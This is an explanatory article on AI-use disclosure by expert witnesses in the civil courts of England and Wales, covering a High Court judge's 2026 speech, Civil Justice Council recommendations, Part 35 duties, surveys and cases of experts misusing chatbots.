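# Disclosure of AI use by expert witnesses in the courts of England and Wales

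## What the judge said and what force it has

Expert witnesses disclose AI use by telling the court and the other side that artificial intelligence helped produce their evidence. As of early December 2026, no civil court rule in England and Wales expressly requires them to do so. At the end of October 2026, the Civil Justice Council (CJC), the statutory body that advises on civil justice, recommended such a rule. On 6 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge who had helped lead the council's work on the subject, urged a conference of expert witnesses to start disclosing at once.

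### Expert witnesses and generative AI

An expert witness gives the court an opinion based on specialist knowledge. For example, a surgeon may say whether an operation fell below a proper standard, or an engineer may say why a wall cracked. A witness of fact tells the court what they saw, heard or did, and gives no expert opinion. Experts often did not see the events in dispute, so they work from documents, measurements and examinations. The judge needs their help to draw conclusions that require specialist training.

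In a substantial civil case, each side usually engages its own expert, with the court's permission. The instructing solicitor, who engages the expert for a party, sends the papers and sets the questions, and the party pays the fee. The expert writes a report, which goes to the other side and to the judge. If the case reaches trial, the opposing barrister may cross-examine the expert on the report. Sometimes the court directs the two sides to share one expert, and they normally share the cost. In either case, the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever pays.

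People other than the expert already have some influence on a report before a judge reads it. Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge who went on to chair the CJC's inquiry into AI, described this help in *Expert Witnesses* (2025), a talk to the Expert Witness Institute. He recalled that a junior barrister's main work in patent cases was helping to prepare the expert evidence and the cross-examination of the other side's expert. Courts have long tolerated this kind of help because the expert can still explain in the witness box how they reached their opinion and why they hold it.

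Generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, produce text, images or other material in answer to a prompt, usually a typed request. The underlying language model builds an answer piece by piece, each time choosing a continuation that fits patterns in the text it was trained on. A continuation can fit those patterns well and still be false. For example, the tool may cite a journal article that does not exist, with plausible authors and page numbers. False material that an AI system presents as real is usually called a hallucination. English lawyers know the problem chiefly from *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with lawyers who had put non-existent cases before a court. *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, cites the warnings in that case as a reason for experts to take care too.

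The other side can easily catch an invented article by searching for it. It is much harder to catch a summary of two thousand pages of medical records that leaves out one awkward entry, or a well-written paragraph of opinion that the expert finds reasonable and adopts without having worked it out. Neither has to contain a hallucination, and an opponent who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to look for either.

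### The keynote of 6 November 2026

Smith spoke at the annual conference of Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, at Church House in Westminster. Solicitors Journal's *High Court judge to speak on AI* (2026) gives the date as Friday 6 November, describes the conference as the largest gathering of expert witnesses in the UK, and puts the previous year's attendance at over 750. The organiser's agenda listed Smith's talk, "Latest rules governing the use of AI by experts", for half an hour from ten o'clock.

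There was clear demand for guidance of this kind. In a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon and the *Law Society Gazette*, the solicitors' trade paper, 89% of respondents agreed that experts in the UK needed specific guidance on AI. The question's wording encouraged agreement, and the respondents were not a random sample of experts, but a figure that high leaves little doubt that many of them were unsure what was expected of them.

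Smith joined the Bar in 1990, became Queen's Counsel in 2009 and has been a High Court judge since 2021, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *Mrs Justice Joanna Smith*. She belongs to the Chancery Division and also sits in the Technology and Construction Court and the Patents Court, where technical evidence is routine. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) describes her as interim deputy president of the High Court's business and property division.

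Her words reached the wider public through the *Gazette*, which headed its report "Start telling us now about AI use", and So's article quotes that report at length. Her main message was that experts should disclose their use of AI now, and that those who do not can expect searching questions in cross-examination. Smith applied the warning to any use of AI tools that "may directly or even indirectly generate or influence the content of your evidence". This broad wording covers an expert who asks a chatbot to draft a section, and arguably one who uses a chatbot to decide which articles to read.

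She also made clear that AI had created no new duties for experts. She said they are still bound by duties of independence, objectivity, transparency and professional competence, and that their credibility depends on complying with them. On this view, experts' existing duties cover disclosure of AI use, which helps to explain why she felt able to ask for it before any rule required it.

For Smith, the key risk "at a more philosophical level" was the erosion of independent judgment and "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent". This worried her more than false citations. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision, such as searching the literature, comparing the results and writing up a conclusion. A court admits an expert's opinion because of the expert's training and experience. If the software did the reasoning and the expert merely signed,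 the judge would be relying on qualifications that had played little part in the answer. Smith called this a "loss of expert integrity". She also warned of poor oversight, too little training, and a weak grasp of what the tools can and cannot do.

Smith did not tell experts to stop using AI. She said that on receiving instructions they should check whether they may use it at all, since intellectual property, data protection or regulatory requirements could prevent them. They should then raise any intended use with the instructing solicitor, even if the instructions do not mention AI. She said that the future belonged to experts who understand the technology and use it "thoughtfully, appropriately, and where necessary, transparently". The words "where necessary" imply that some uses need no disclosure.

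### Why the speech does not bind anyone

*Canadian Lawyer* published So's article under a headline in which the judge "instructs" expert witnesses, and the subheading called her remarks an "instruction". The *Gazette* wrote that she "urges" them, which is more accurate. So writes at one point that Smith "encouraged" immediate disclosure.

A judge can order a party or a witness to do something in a case before the court, and a High Court judgment can settle a point of law, which the lower courts must then follow. A conference speech does neither, because it decides no dispute and nobody has argued the other side. The speech therefore placed no new duty on an expert who signed a report on 7 November without disclosing the use of AI. If that omission was wrong, it was because it breached duties that already existed on 5 November.

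Smith's phrasing fits this reading. She spoke of the declaration in the future tense, saying that it "will need to" give enough information for effective scrutiny. She said the working group "envisage" that it may include the method, confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose and, exceptionally, the name of the tool. She said of telling the solicitor first, "I think it makes good practical sense". People do not usually describe compliance with a binding rule in those terms. The agenda's title referred to "latest rules", which overstated the law at the time. Kennedys observed earlier in 2026 that Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules (CPR), which governs expert evidence in civil cases, contained no specific guidance for experts on AI.

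The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is advice from a professional body and, like her speech, is respectable but has no legal force. In its foreword, Lord Neuberger, a former President of the Supreme Court, "very strongly" recommends that all expert witnesses read it, which gives it standing in the profession.

Even so, an expert would be unwise to ignore the speech, mainly because of the threat of cross-examination. An opposing barrister needs no new rule to ask whether AI wrote part of a report. How an expert reached an opinion has always been a proper subject for cross-examination, and a senior judge has now told several hundred experts to expect the question. An expert who has to admit in the witness box to AI use that the report left out will look worse than one who disclosed it on the first page.

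A report that an expert finishes this winter may not come before a trial judge for a year or more, and by then a rule on disclosing AI use may exist. Whether it would apply to reports already served would depend on transitional provisions that have not yet been published, but a judge used to seeing declarations may well be less patient with a report that lacks one. Judges also need not wait for the rule. They have wide powers to control evidence in the cases they manage, and could order the experts in a particular case to state how they used AI. Such an order would bind those experts, and its authority would come from the judge's existing powers under the court rules rather than from the speech.

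The speech cannot ensure that experts are treated equally. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, reports that the working group based its recommendation on transparency and on a level playing field between experts. Voluntary disclosure provides transparency when experts choose to disclose, but it may put those who do at a disadvantage. Suppose that two opposing experts both used AI to sort the same documents, and only one said so. The expert who disclosed it has given the other side a line of questioning, while the one who didn't will face those questions only if somebody thinks to ask. A binding rule would put both under the same obligation, which is a large part of the case for having one.

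### The council and its working group

The CJC's statutory functions include keeping the civil justice system under review and considering how to make it more accessible, fair and efficient. The council cannot make rules itself. According to Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation*, it advises the Lord Chancellor (the government minister responsible for the courts), the judiciary and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which drafts and makes the CPR.

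The Civil Justice Council agreed at its strategy meeting in January 2025 to set up a working group on the use of AI by legal representatives, according to its page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The terms of reference on that page mention expert reports, but the only users of AI they mention are legal representatives. The version in the council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), refers to preparation "by legal representatives and experts". The addition is important because an expert can use AI without the solicitor knowing.

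The council lists eight members. Birss was the chair and Smith the deputy chair, although So's article calls her co-chair. The others were:

- Dan Hoadley, the council's member for digital technology and information
- Professor Sue Prince, a lay representative
- John Cuss, a solicitor
- Dr John Sorabji, a barrister
- Shobana Iyer, for the Bar Council, which represents barristers
- Lisa McClory, for the Law Society, which represents solicitors

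No member of the group represented expert witnesses, so their views had to reach it through the consultation. The group opened the consultation with the interim report on 17 February 2026 and published the outcome in July. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) quoted the group as still asking whether existing mechanisms, such as statements of truth and cross-examination, might be enough to deal with AI's influence on evidence. For experts, however, the group's "direction of travel" was already towards "proportionate transparency".

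The final report followed at the end of October. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports 15 recommendations, including one that experts should have to declare any AI use that produced or shaped the substance of their reports. By contrast, Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that a lawyer who puts their name to a document and takes professional responsibility for it would not have to declare help from AI.

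### How the recommendation could become binding

The changes proposed in the council's report would not all have the same force. Carolino reports that the group wants to amend the CPR to add a declaration about AI to expert evidence, and to revise the guidance for experts. According to So, that guidance dates from 2014. It covers how experts and solicitors should work together in civil claims. Under a practice direction, they are expected to have regard to it, but it does not have the force of a rule. The group also wants a new practice direction, a binding supplement to the rules, mainly to gather in one place what courts already expect of lawyers who use AI.

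The Rule Committee would take the next step in amending the CPR. It can adopt the council's proposal, reword it, consult again or decline to act. If it makes a rule, the Civil Procedure Act 1997 requires it to submit the rule to the Lord Chancellor, who may allow or disallow it. An allowed rule takes the form of a statutory instrument, a type of secondary legislation, which either House of Parliament can annul. Practice directions do not need to go before Parliament. The Lord Chief Justice or a nominated judge, in practice usually the Master of the Rolls, makes them with the Lord Chancellor's agreement.

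Whether a disclosure requirement is introduced by rule or by practice direction could affect how quickly it is introduced and how much force it has. Part 35 sets out experts' duties and the court's powers, while Practice Direction 35 lists what an expert's report must contain. A declaration about AI use would fit in that list. A rule would carry more authority, since a practice direction cannot override one, but the practical effect for an expert drafting a report would be much the same.

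People who favour the proposal hold the important posts. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the most senior civil judge, chairs the CJC and, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *EWI welcomes three new Board Members*, the Rule Committee. When the report came out, he praised its "targeted safeguards where they are needed". His successor will be Birss, who led the working group. The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Senior judicial appointments* lists Birss as President of the Business and Property Division since November 2025, and Legal Futures described him in October 2026 as the incoming Master of the Rolls. If the two chairs pass to him with the office, he will preside over the committee that decides what to do with his group's report. An outright refusal is therefore unlikely. The final wording is harder to predict, because the committee has other members and is used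 to rewriting what it receives.

No draft rule or practice direction was publicly known by early December 2026, and the press reports on the council's recommendations give no date for one. The speech is the main public development since the report. Changes to the CPR generally take effect in April or October. April 2027 would be early for a new rule, and October 2027 looks more realistic. The council could revise its own guidance sooner.

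### Which courts the rule would cover

The proposal covers only civil cases in England and Wales, although headlines refer to a "UK judge" and "UK civil proceedings". Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts and rules of procedure, so neither the CPR nor a recommendation to amend them applies there. The CPR govern civil cases in the County Court, the High Court and the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal, such as claims about contracts, injuries, property and professional negligence. Most of Part 35 does not apply to small claims, so experts in low-value disputes might not have to make a declaration if the committee placed it in that part.

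Family and criminal courts have separate procedural codes, each with its own part on experts. This matters to Smith's audience because Bond Solon's programme that afternoon included parallel sessions for experts in family and criminal work. An amended Part 35 would not bind a psychologist who assesses parents, or a forensic scientist who reports on DNA, when working in those courts. Smith's reasoning still applies to them, since they also owe an overriding duty to the court. *Cornwall Council v M*, which So's article discusses alongside the speech, is a family case. The judge declined to give much weight to a social worker's report because of the part Microsoft Copilot had played in it.

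Legal Futures reports that the Court of Appeal's criminal division has already addressed witnesses' use of AI. Spencer West's *AI in the Courtroom*, a law firm's note on the interim report, says the CJC has signalled that it may do further work on parts of the justice system beyond the civil courts. Until that work produces results, an expert who gives evidence in both civil and family cases may have to follow different rules on AI in each.

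## What experts must already tell the court

Smith told experts that AI had not changed their duties, which she said include transparency. If she is right, an expert who relied on AI without saying so in their report may already be in breach, depending on the wording of the rules, most of which predate ChatGPT by many years.

### The duty to the court

Rule 35.3 in the Ministry of Justice's *PART 35* gives experts an overriding duty to help the court on matters within their expertise. Rule 35.2 defines an expert as "a person" instructed to give or prepare expert evidence. A chatbot therefore cannot be the expert, and anything it contributes must reach the court as the opinion of a human who is responsible for it. Kennedys argues that experts' duties under Part 35 oblige them to check the accuracy of information from AI, as they would for any other research source. Experts can do this checking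 without disclosing that they used AI.

The rule does not spell out what helping the court involves. The classic account comes from *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993). The ship ran aground in April 1985, and her crew abandoned her after a fire. According to the Estates Gazette, the insurer refused to pay because it believed that people with an interest in the ship had arranged both events. Mr Justice Cresswell found for the owner, and his judgment listed seven duties of expert witnesses. The Court of Appeal later reversed the result but, according to the UK Register of Expert Witnesses' *The ‘Cresswell’ Principles of Expert Evidence*, endorsed the list. Lord Woolf also commended it in his report on civil justice, which led to the present rules.

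Most of the seven duties now appear in paragraphs 2.1 to 2.5 of Practice Direction 35 (PD 35). Experts must give objective, unbiased opinions and must not act as advocates. They must consider facts that count against their view. They must say when a question falls outside their expertise or when they cannot reach a definite opinion, and tell the parties if they later change their mind on something material.

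Cresswell's list, which the Expert Witness Institute's *Ikarian Reefer* sets out in full, went further than the practice direction in two ways. He held that expert evidence should be, "and should be seen to be", the independent product of the expert. Paragraph 2.1 requires independence but omits the words about being seen. He also required experts to give the other side any calculations, analyses, measurements or similar documents to which their evidence refers. Both points help anyone who argues for disclosure, and the second would cover an analysis by AI. But it applies only to documents the evidence refers to, so it does not require an expert who never mentions the AI analysis to hand it over.

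The duty to give reasons comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016). Miss Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, was injured when she slipped on an icy footpath while working. Her expert, an engineer, testified that anti-slip attachments for her boots would have reduced the risk. He cited published research, his own experience of wearing the attachments and other employers who supplied them. The justices held that an expert must explain the basis of any opinion that goes beyond personal observation, and that a bare assertion is worthless. A court can properly evaluate an opinion only if the expert discloses the premises and reasoning behind it. The case is Scottish, but Samuels notes in *The expert witness as seen by the Supreme Court* that the principles also apply in England.

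If a chatbot supplies one of the premises, such as the usual recovery time after a fracture, *Kennedy* requires the expert to state the figure and give a basis for it. The expert must then either find a proper source or admit that the figure came from a chatbot. The requirement is much less effective when the chatbot also supplies the reasoning. Language models write fluent reasons, so a report can argue step by step from premises to conclusion even though the expert worked out none of the reasoning.

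A later Supreme Court case on unchallenged expert evidence makes this more awkward. Falcon Chambers' *Case Note re Tui v Griffiths 2023 UKSC 48* explains that an opponent need not challenge a bare assertion, but that fairness normally requires them to cross-examine on reasoning that merely looks inadequate. An opinion written by AI will nearly always come with reasons, so the opponent cannot safely ignore it, however little thought the expert gave it.

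### What a report must contain

Rule 35.10 requires every expert's report to comply with PD 35. Under paragraph 3.2 of the Ministry of Justice's *PRACTICE DIRECTION 35*, the report must:

1. set out how the expert is qualified
2. list the literature or other material on which the expert relied in making the report
3. set out the substance of all facts and instructions that are material to the opinions
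4. make clear which of the facts are within the expert's own knowledge
5. identify whoever carried out any examination, measurement, test or experiment that the expert used, with that person's qualifications and whether the expert supervised the work
6. summarise the range of opinion, if there is one, and give reasons for the expert's own view
7. summarise the conclusions
8. state any qualification to which the opinion is subject
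9. state that the expert understands and has complied with the duty to the court, and is aware of Part 35, PD 35 and the 2014 Guidance

Judges take the list seriously. Bond Solon's *Expert Witness* describes a case in which Master Cook gave little weight to a report on Belgian law because it did not comply with Part 35.

Paragraph 3.3 also requires a statement of truth in fixed wording. The expert confirms having made clear which facts are within their own knowledge and which are not, and that those within their knowledge are true. The expert also confirms that the opinions expressed "represent my true and complete professional opinions", and acknowledges that anyone who makes a false statement in a document verified by a statement of truth, without honestly believing it, may face proceedings for contempt of court.

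An expert who reads a paragraph drafted by AI, agrees with it and signs can make this statement honestly, because the wording covers whether they hold the opinion, not how they formed it. The distinction between facts within and outside the expert's knowledge does not reveal AI use either. A surgeon who learns from a patient's records that she fell in March would class the fall as outside their own knowledge, and would do the same after learning it from an AI summary of those records.

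The Civil Justice Council's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) explains how to meet these requirements in practice. It covers topics from choosing an expert to the form of the report, and took effect eight years before the release of ChatGPT. Its statement of truth lacks the warning about contempt, so an expert should copy the wording from PD 35.

Under its paragraph 56, an expert who relies on scientific or technical tests should state the method and who carried out the tests. An engineer who used an AI tool to detect cracks in drone photographs would find it hard to describe the method without mentioning the tool.

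Paragraphs 59 and 60 deal with the range of opinion in a field. An expert who takes the range from published sources should explain those sources, and an expert who has no such source should make clear that the range is based on their own judgment. A range that the expert took from a chatbot and did not check has neither basis, so the expert could not honestly present it under either paragraph.

The Guidance also offers a test of independence, which is whether the expert would express the same opinion if another party gave the same instructions. This test works well for detecting bias towards a client, but it does not detect the outsourcing that worried Smith, because an expert who let the same chatbot write the opinion for either side would pass it.

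### The argument that experts must already disclose AI

The best textual argument for disclosure rests on the words "other material" in paragraph 3.2(2). The drafters did not limit the requirement to publications, and they applied it to material relied on in "making the report", which is wider than forming an opinion. A surgeon who reads a chatbot's summary of a patient's records instead of the records has relied on the summary. If the report lists only the records, it misleads the judge about what the surgeon read.

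Paragraph 3.2(5), on tests and examinations, supports the argument by analogy. If an engineer's junior colleague measures a crack in a wall, the engineer must identify the colleague, give their qualifications and state whether the engineer supervised them. The court can then decide how far to trust work that the engineer did not do. It would be odd if experts had to disclose help from a qualified assistant but not from software that has no qualifications and may have worked unsupervised.

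Judges already react badly when an expert conceals reliance on other people's work. Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2026) reports on a trial between Nord Stream, the owner of two gas pipelines, and its insurers. Nord Stream's pipeline engineer did not make clear in his written reports that he had relied on other people's modelling. Dame Clare Moulder, the judge, gave no weight to his views on the mechanics of an explosion. She also found that he had speculated in the witness box to defend his client's position, so it is hard to tell how much the omission alone would have counted against him.

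Smith has enforced these requirements herself. The Expert Witness Institute's *Dana UK Axle Ltd v Freudenberg FST GmbH* describes a 2021 case in which she refused to let a company rely on its technical experts' reports, in large part because the experts had not disclosed all the instructions and information they had received from the company. The undisclosed contributions in both cases came from people, but the court's reason for wanting to know about them applies to AI as well.

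### The argument that they need not

The same provisions also support the opposite reading, in which "literature or other material" means the sources of information behind an opinion, not the tools used to find or sort them. Experts do not list the search engines they use. If a chatbot leads the surgeon to five articles and the surgeon reads them, the articles are the material. A paragraph drafted by AI fits that phrase even less well, because once the surgeon adopts it, it is part of the report rather than something the report relies on.

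Under paragraph 3.2(5), an expert who relies on an examination, measurement, test or experiment must say who carried it out and give the qualifications of "that person". Software is not a person, so the natural reading is that an expert who runs a program does the work personally, as an accountant does with a spreadsheet. On that reading, an expert who used AI can truthfully write "I carried out this analysis". It is also not obvious that summarising records or drafting prose falls within the paragraph at all.

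The duty to set out instructions covers what the solicitor tells the expert, but not what the expert types into a chatbot. The Guidance defines instructions to include all material that solicitors send, so an expert who receives a chronology that the solicitor made with AI must list it, but need not find out or state how the solicitor made it.

The people responsible for the rules have not acted as though experts have a general duty to disclose AI use. In its interim report of February 2026, the Civil Justice Council found it difficult to see why experts should "necessarily" disclose using AI for research or to extract material from voluminous documents. That is hard to reconcile with the view that paragraph 3.2(2) already requires such disclosure. A month later, the New Law Journal's *Experts warned—AI use must be transparent* (2026) reported that courts "may soon expect" disclosure, which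 implies they did not yet expect it.

Judges addressed AI expressly in the new guide to the Technology and Construction Court, published in July 2026. The section on AI, which Deka Chambers reproduces in full, requires legal representatives to disclose their use of AI if they are in doubt about whether to mention it. It contains no equivalent instruction for experts.

Smith's appeal to transparency has less support in the text than her appeal to independence. Neither Part 35 nor PD 35 names a general duty of transparency. The Civil Justice Council's Guidance requires transparency of single joint experts, whom two or more parties instruct together, and calls it "the imperative" when any expert sets out their instructions. A judge could still infer a wider duty from the obligation to help the court, especially when read with *Kennedy*.

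### The gap that a declaration would fill

The argument against a general duty to disclose AI use is stronger on the present wording. But some omissions are still not excusable, and much depends on what the software did. An expert who used an AI tool to calculate lost profits must explain the calculation. An expert who read only a summary of the records must not give the impression of having read the records themselves. An expert who used a chatbot to write about a subject outside their field must say that it is outside their field, whether or not they mention the chatbot.

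The harder case is a surgeon who examines the patient, reads the records, and then asks a chatbot for a view on the patient's long-term recovery. The surgeon finds the answer convincing, checks the articles it cites and includes the answer in the report. The report lists the records and the articles, identifies the surgeon as the person who examined the patient, gives reasons and ends with a statement of truth that the surgeon honestly believes. It can probably satisfy every item in paragraph 3.2 without mentioning AI. But its central judgment came from the chatbot, which is the risk that Smith put first.

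The surgeon may still have broken the rules. Paragraph 2.1 requires the evidence to be the expert's independent product, and there is a good argument that this opinion was not. But the paragraph also refers to "the pressures of litigation", and the older cases behind it dealt with evidence that lawyers had shaped. Even if a judge read the paragraph more broadly, the other side would first have to discover what had happened, and nothing in the report would prompt them to ask.

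An AI declaration would prompt experts to disclose their use of AI. Whether one was needed would depend on whether AI had generated or influenced the substantive content of the report, so nobody would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as literature, a test or an instruction. According to Legal Futures, the CJC wants the declaration to contain enough detail for the other parties and the court to scrutinise and test the evidence effectively. The existing rules already require that detail for an assistant's measurements or a solicitor's instructions, but they cover AI use only when it happens to fall into one of the existing categories.

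A declaration would also help careful experts, who now have to decide for themselves what "other material" covers and may reasonably disagree. The Expert Witness Institute reports that the CJC also wants to add good practice on AI to the 2014 Guidance, which could settle some borderline cases.

Declaring AI use would not make every use acceptable. An expert who declared that they had only signed an opinion generated by a chatbot would be admitting that the report was not their independent product.

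## How experts use AI and where it has gone wrong

A duty to declare AI use would matter little if hardly any experts used AI, or if they used it only to correct spelling. Surveys give a rough idea of how many experts use it and what they use it for. The evidence of harm comes from a handful of court cases, mostly American.

### How many experts use AI

Bond Solon (2024) surveyed 537 expert witnesses in September 2024, and 9.31% said they used AI in their expert witness work. A year later, in Bond Solon (2025), the share who said they had used it had roughly doubled to 20% (106 of 525).

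Most respondents to these surveys are experienced, and most are medical professionals. In 2025, 64% had worked as experts for more than ten years, 71% were in medicine or healthcare, and 454 of the 525 gave evidence in the civil courts. Bond Solon's business is training experts, so its respondents probably take more interest in the rules than the average expert.

They are also a small part of the profession. *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* (Hilborne, 2026) reports on research commissioned by the Expert Witness Institute, which estimated that 31,000 people in the UK do expert witness work, 7,500 of them regularly. If a fifth of the 31,000 used AI, that would be about 6,200 experts, but the survey reached fewer than 2% of the profession and its respondents were not chosen at random. The Institute's research also found that 41% held no expert witness qualification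 or accreditation, and that the largest group spent no more than a fifth of their working time on cases, so guidance from professional bodies may never reach many of them.

The 20% figure is also uncertain because respondents disagreed about what counts as AI. One who had answered yes wrote "never use generative AI", then described using it to check phrasing. Another suggested that all experts use AI, whether they know it or not, because every search engine now contains it. By that definition, some of the 419 who answered no would count as AI users, since they had presumably used a search engine.

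The figure is more than a year old, and the true share is probably well above 20%. Bond Solon cited the accountancy firm KPMG's finding that 65% of UK workers were already using AI intentionally for work in 2025. Bond Solon attributed the experts' reluctance to uncertainty about when AI was appropriate. Lawyers have been far less hesitant. In LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, 94% used generative AI. LexisNexis sells AI tools to lawyers and has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would mean that many experts now take instructions from solicitors who use AI.

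AI-generated text can enter a report through the instructing solicitor, even if the expert never uses AI. Bond Solon learned of a solicitor who insisted on giving an expert an AI-generated draft report, and asked its survey respondents whether they would accept such an instruction. Seventy-one, or 14%, said yes. Some explained that they would rewrite the draft to fit their own opinion, or would use it only for pointers. Others said that an expert could adopt the draft's reasoning without noticing. According to Kennedys, Mr Justice Waksman, then head of the Technology and Construction Court, raised the 14% figure as a concern at Bond Solon's 2025 conference.

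### What experts use it for

Bond Solon printed the comments of the experts who had used AI. They described using it for:

- searching for articles, clinical guidelines and other sources
- summarising medical records, statements and other long documents, or turning them into a chronology
- recording and transcribing interviews, with products such as Heidi, Otter and Plaud
- correcting grammar, rewording sentences and putting technical terms into plain English
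- drafting paragraphs, or sorting the notes of an interview into the sections of a report
- analysing data, checking spreadsheets and working out hours of care
- testing the expert's own opinion against counter-arguments

Research was the most common use. Some who commented also described limits they set themselves. One expert uses AI to turn bullet points from interviews with parents into sentences, but not for analysis. Another uses it to summarise long documents but still reads all of them, although perhaps three-quarters are not directly relevant. But one respondent's entire answer was "Records review and writing the report", which covers most of what an expert does before trial.

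Experts expressed similar views in a survey that the Expert Witness Institute sent to its members in January 2026. *The admin behind the expertise* (Berney-Edwards, 2026) reports that most of the 184 respondents were open to technology that helps them find and organise information, but resisted anything that affected their professional judgment. The Institute ran the survey with a company that is developing software for experts, and the questions were mainly about administration.

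Experts also use AI other than chatbots. *AI in the witness box*, by Tanna and Bridge, mentions forensic analysis, medical diagnostics and financial modelling. A program that a hospital uses every day to read scans has usually had some testing for that job, but a general chatbot that an expert asks about a scan may not have. The known court cases all involve general tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot.

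Several respondents had seen these tools make mistakes. One used ChatGPT only to convert long tables from PDF to Word, and found that it tended to summarise them instead. Another, short of time, tried AI on a large batch of late documents and wrote afterwards, "Once bitten twice shy". A third found that paragraphs lost their emphasis when Copilot redrafted them. These experts noticed the problems because they compared the output with the original.

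### Invented sources

The best-known failure by an expert is in *Kohls v Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota. The state had made it a crime to spread deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to influence an election. A maker of political parody videos and a state legislator challenged the law. To defend it, the state's Attorney General filed a statement by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology.

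Hancock's statement cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. After the challengers' lawyers noticed the errors, Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to help draft the statement. He had left notes in the text to remind himself to add citations, and the model had replaced the notes with citations of its own. He stood by the points the citations were meant to support.

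In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded an expert witness's evidence and refused to let the Attorney General file a corrected version. She accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone, and she did not object to experts using AI for research. But he had signed the statement under penalty of perjury without checking it, which she said destroyed his credibility with the court. She wrote that an expert on AI and misinformation had fallen for "the siren call of relying too heavily on AI". The English High Court quoted her remarks five months later in *Ayinde*, the case about lawyers' false citations.

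The Expert Witness Institute concludes from the case that experts should not assume they will spot an error "by eye" just because they know the subject. Expertise can even make an invented article harder to notice, because the article has the kind of title the expert would expect, is attributed to people who work in the field, and supports something the expert already believes.

Language models invent sources partly because many of them produce an answer even when they lack the information to give a correct one. One of Bond Solon's respondents asked AI fairly simple questions in their own specialism, already knowing the answers, and found its replies "confident but wrong". Kennedys quote official guidance warning judges that wrong answers "are not infrequent".

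Searching for the title of a cited article shows whether it exists, but somebody has to read the article to tell whether the report describes it correctly. One of Bond Solon's respondents, who uses ChatGPT to review literature and always checks the references, had never found a false one but had found several cases where ChatGPT missed "subtle differences". Such an error could mean confusing a treatment that helped most patients in a trial with one that helped most patients of the claimant's age.

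Searching for the titles of cited works does not catch errors outside the reference list. In *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) warn American lawyers that AI can also put fake credentials and faulty calculations into an expert's report.

### Answers that nobody can reproduce

In October 2024, a court in Saratoga County, New York, decided *Matter of Weber*, in which a trust beneficiary complained that the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the money. The beneficiary's expert produced a faulty calculation of the trust's losses, and said in evidence that he had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his figures.

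The expert could not remember what he had typed into Copilot or say which sources it had used. He also could not explain how Copilot worked or how it arrived at an answer. The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in a named fund from the end of 2004 to the end of January 2021, and repeated the question on other court computers. The answers were about $949,000, about $948,000 and a little over $951,000.

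The gap between the highest and lowest figures is only about 0.3%, which would rarely change the result of a case. The judge was more concerned that the figures differed at all. The question has one correct answer, and a spreadsheet that holds the fund's past returns will produce the same figure every time. A language model usually picks each piece of its answer partly at random from the likely options, so the same question can produce different text and numbers. The companies that run these tools also change them often, so an expert who repeats a question at trial a year later may be using a different model.

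Close agreement would not have proved the figures right either, because three similar answers can all be wrong. To test the figures, the court needed the fund's returns and the method of calculation. The expert could supply neither for Copilot's part of the work.

Schopf held that lawyers have a duty to disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that the court should first hold a hearing on whether the method is reliable. This was one local court's ruling on New York law, but it came two years before the Civil Justice Council's recommendation and responded to the same problem. The expert's use of Copilot was not the judge's only reason for rejecting the expert's figures.

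A similar problem arose with a witness of fact in an English family case, *M v F* (2026). *AI in the family courts*, by the family lawyer julia507, reports that the witness had used AI to help prepare a statement and answered detailed questions about how, but the judge was still unclear about the process. Nothing suggests that the witness was hiding anything. People do not remember a series of typed requests the way they remember reading a document or examining a patient, and unless they keep the record, nobody can reconstruct what happened.

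Checking the citations would not have revealed the problem in either case. An expert can avoid it altogether by running the calculation in a spreadsheet and keeping the file. One who uses an AI tool can at least save the prompts and answers so that the other side can see what the tool produced.

### A conclusion chosen in advance

In January 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, Texas, killed three people and wrecked nearby homes. A hose had leaked flammable gas, which ignited when an employee turned on the lights. Homeowners sued 3M, which serviced the factory's gas detectors. In one of the trials, 3M relied on the engineer Autenrieth. He charged $475 an hour and earned $90,000 for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). At that rate, he billed for about 190 hours.

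Before the trial, one of the homeowners' lawyers found a five-page "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. The lawyers were questioning Autenrieth under oath at the time, and paused for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT records. He returned with 350 pages. The homeowners claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of his report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). 404 Media's *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’*, which drew on the court documents, says only that he used it to write significant portions.

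Autenrieth's prompts did more damage than the percentage. He had asked ChatGPT for an "exceptional" report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault", which reads as though he had settled the conclusion before the analysis. He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" That question gave the jury reason to wonder whether he knew the subject at all.

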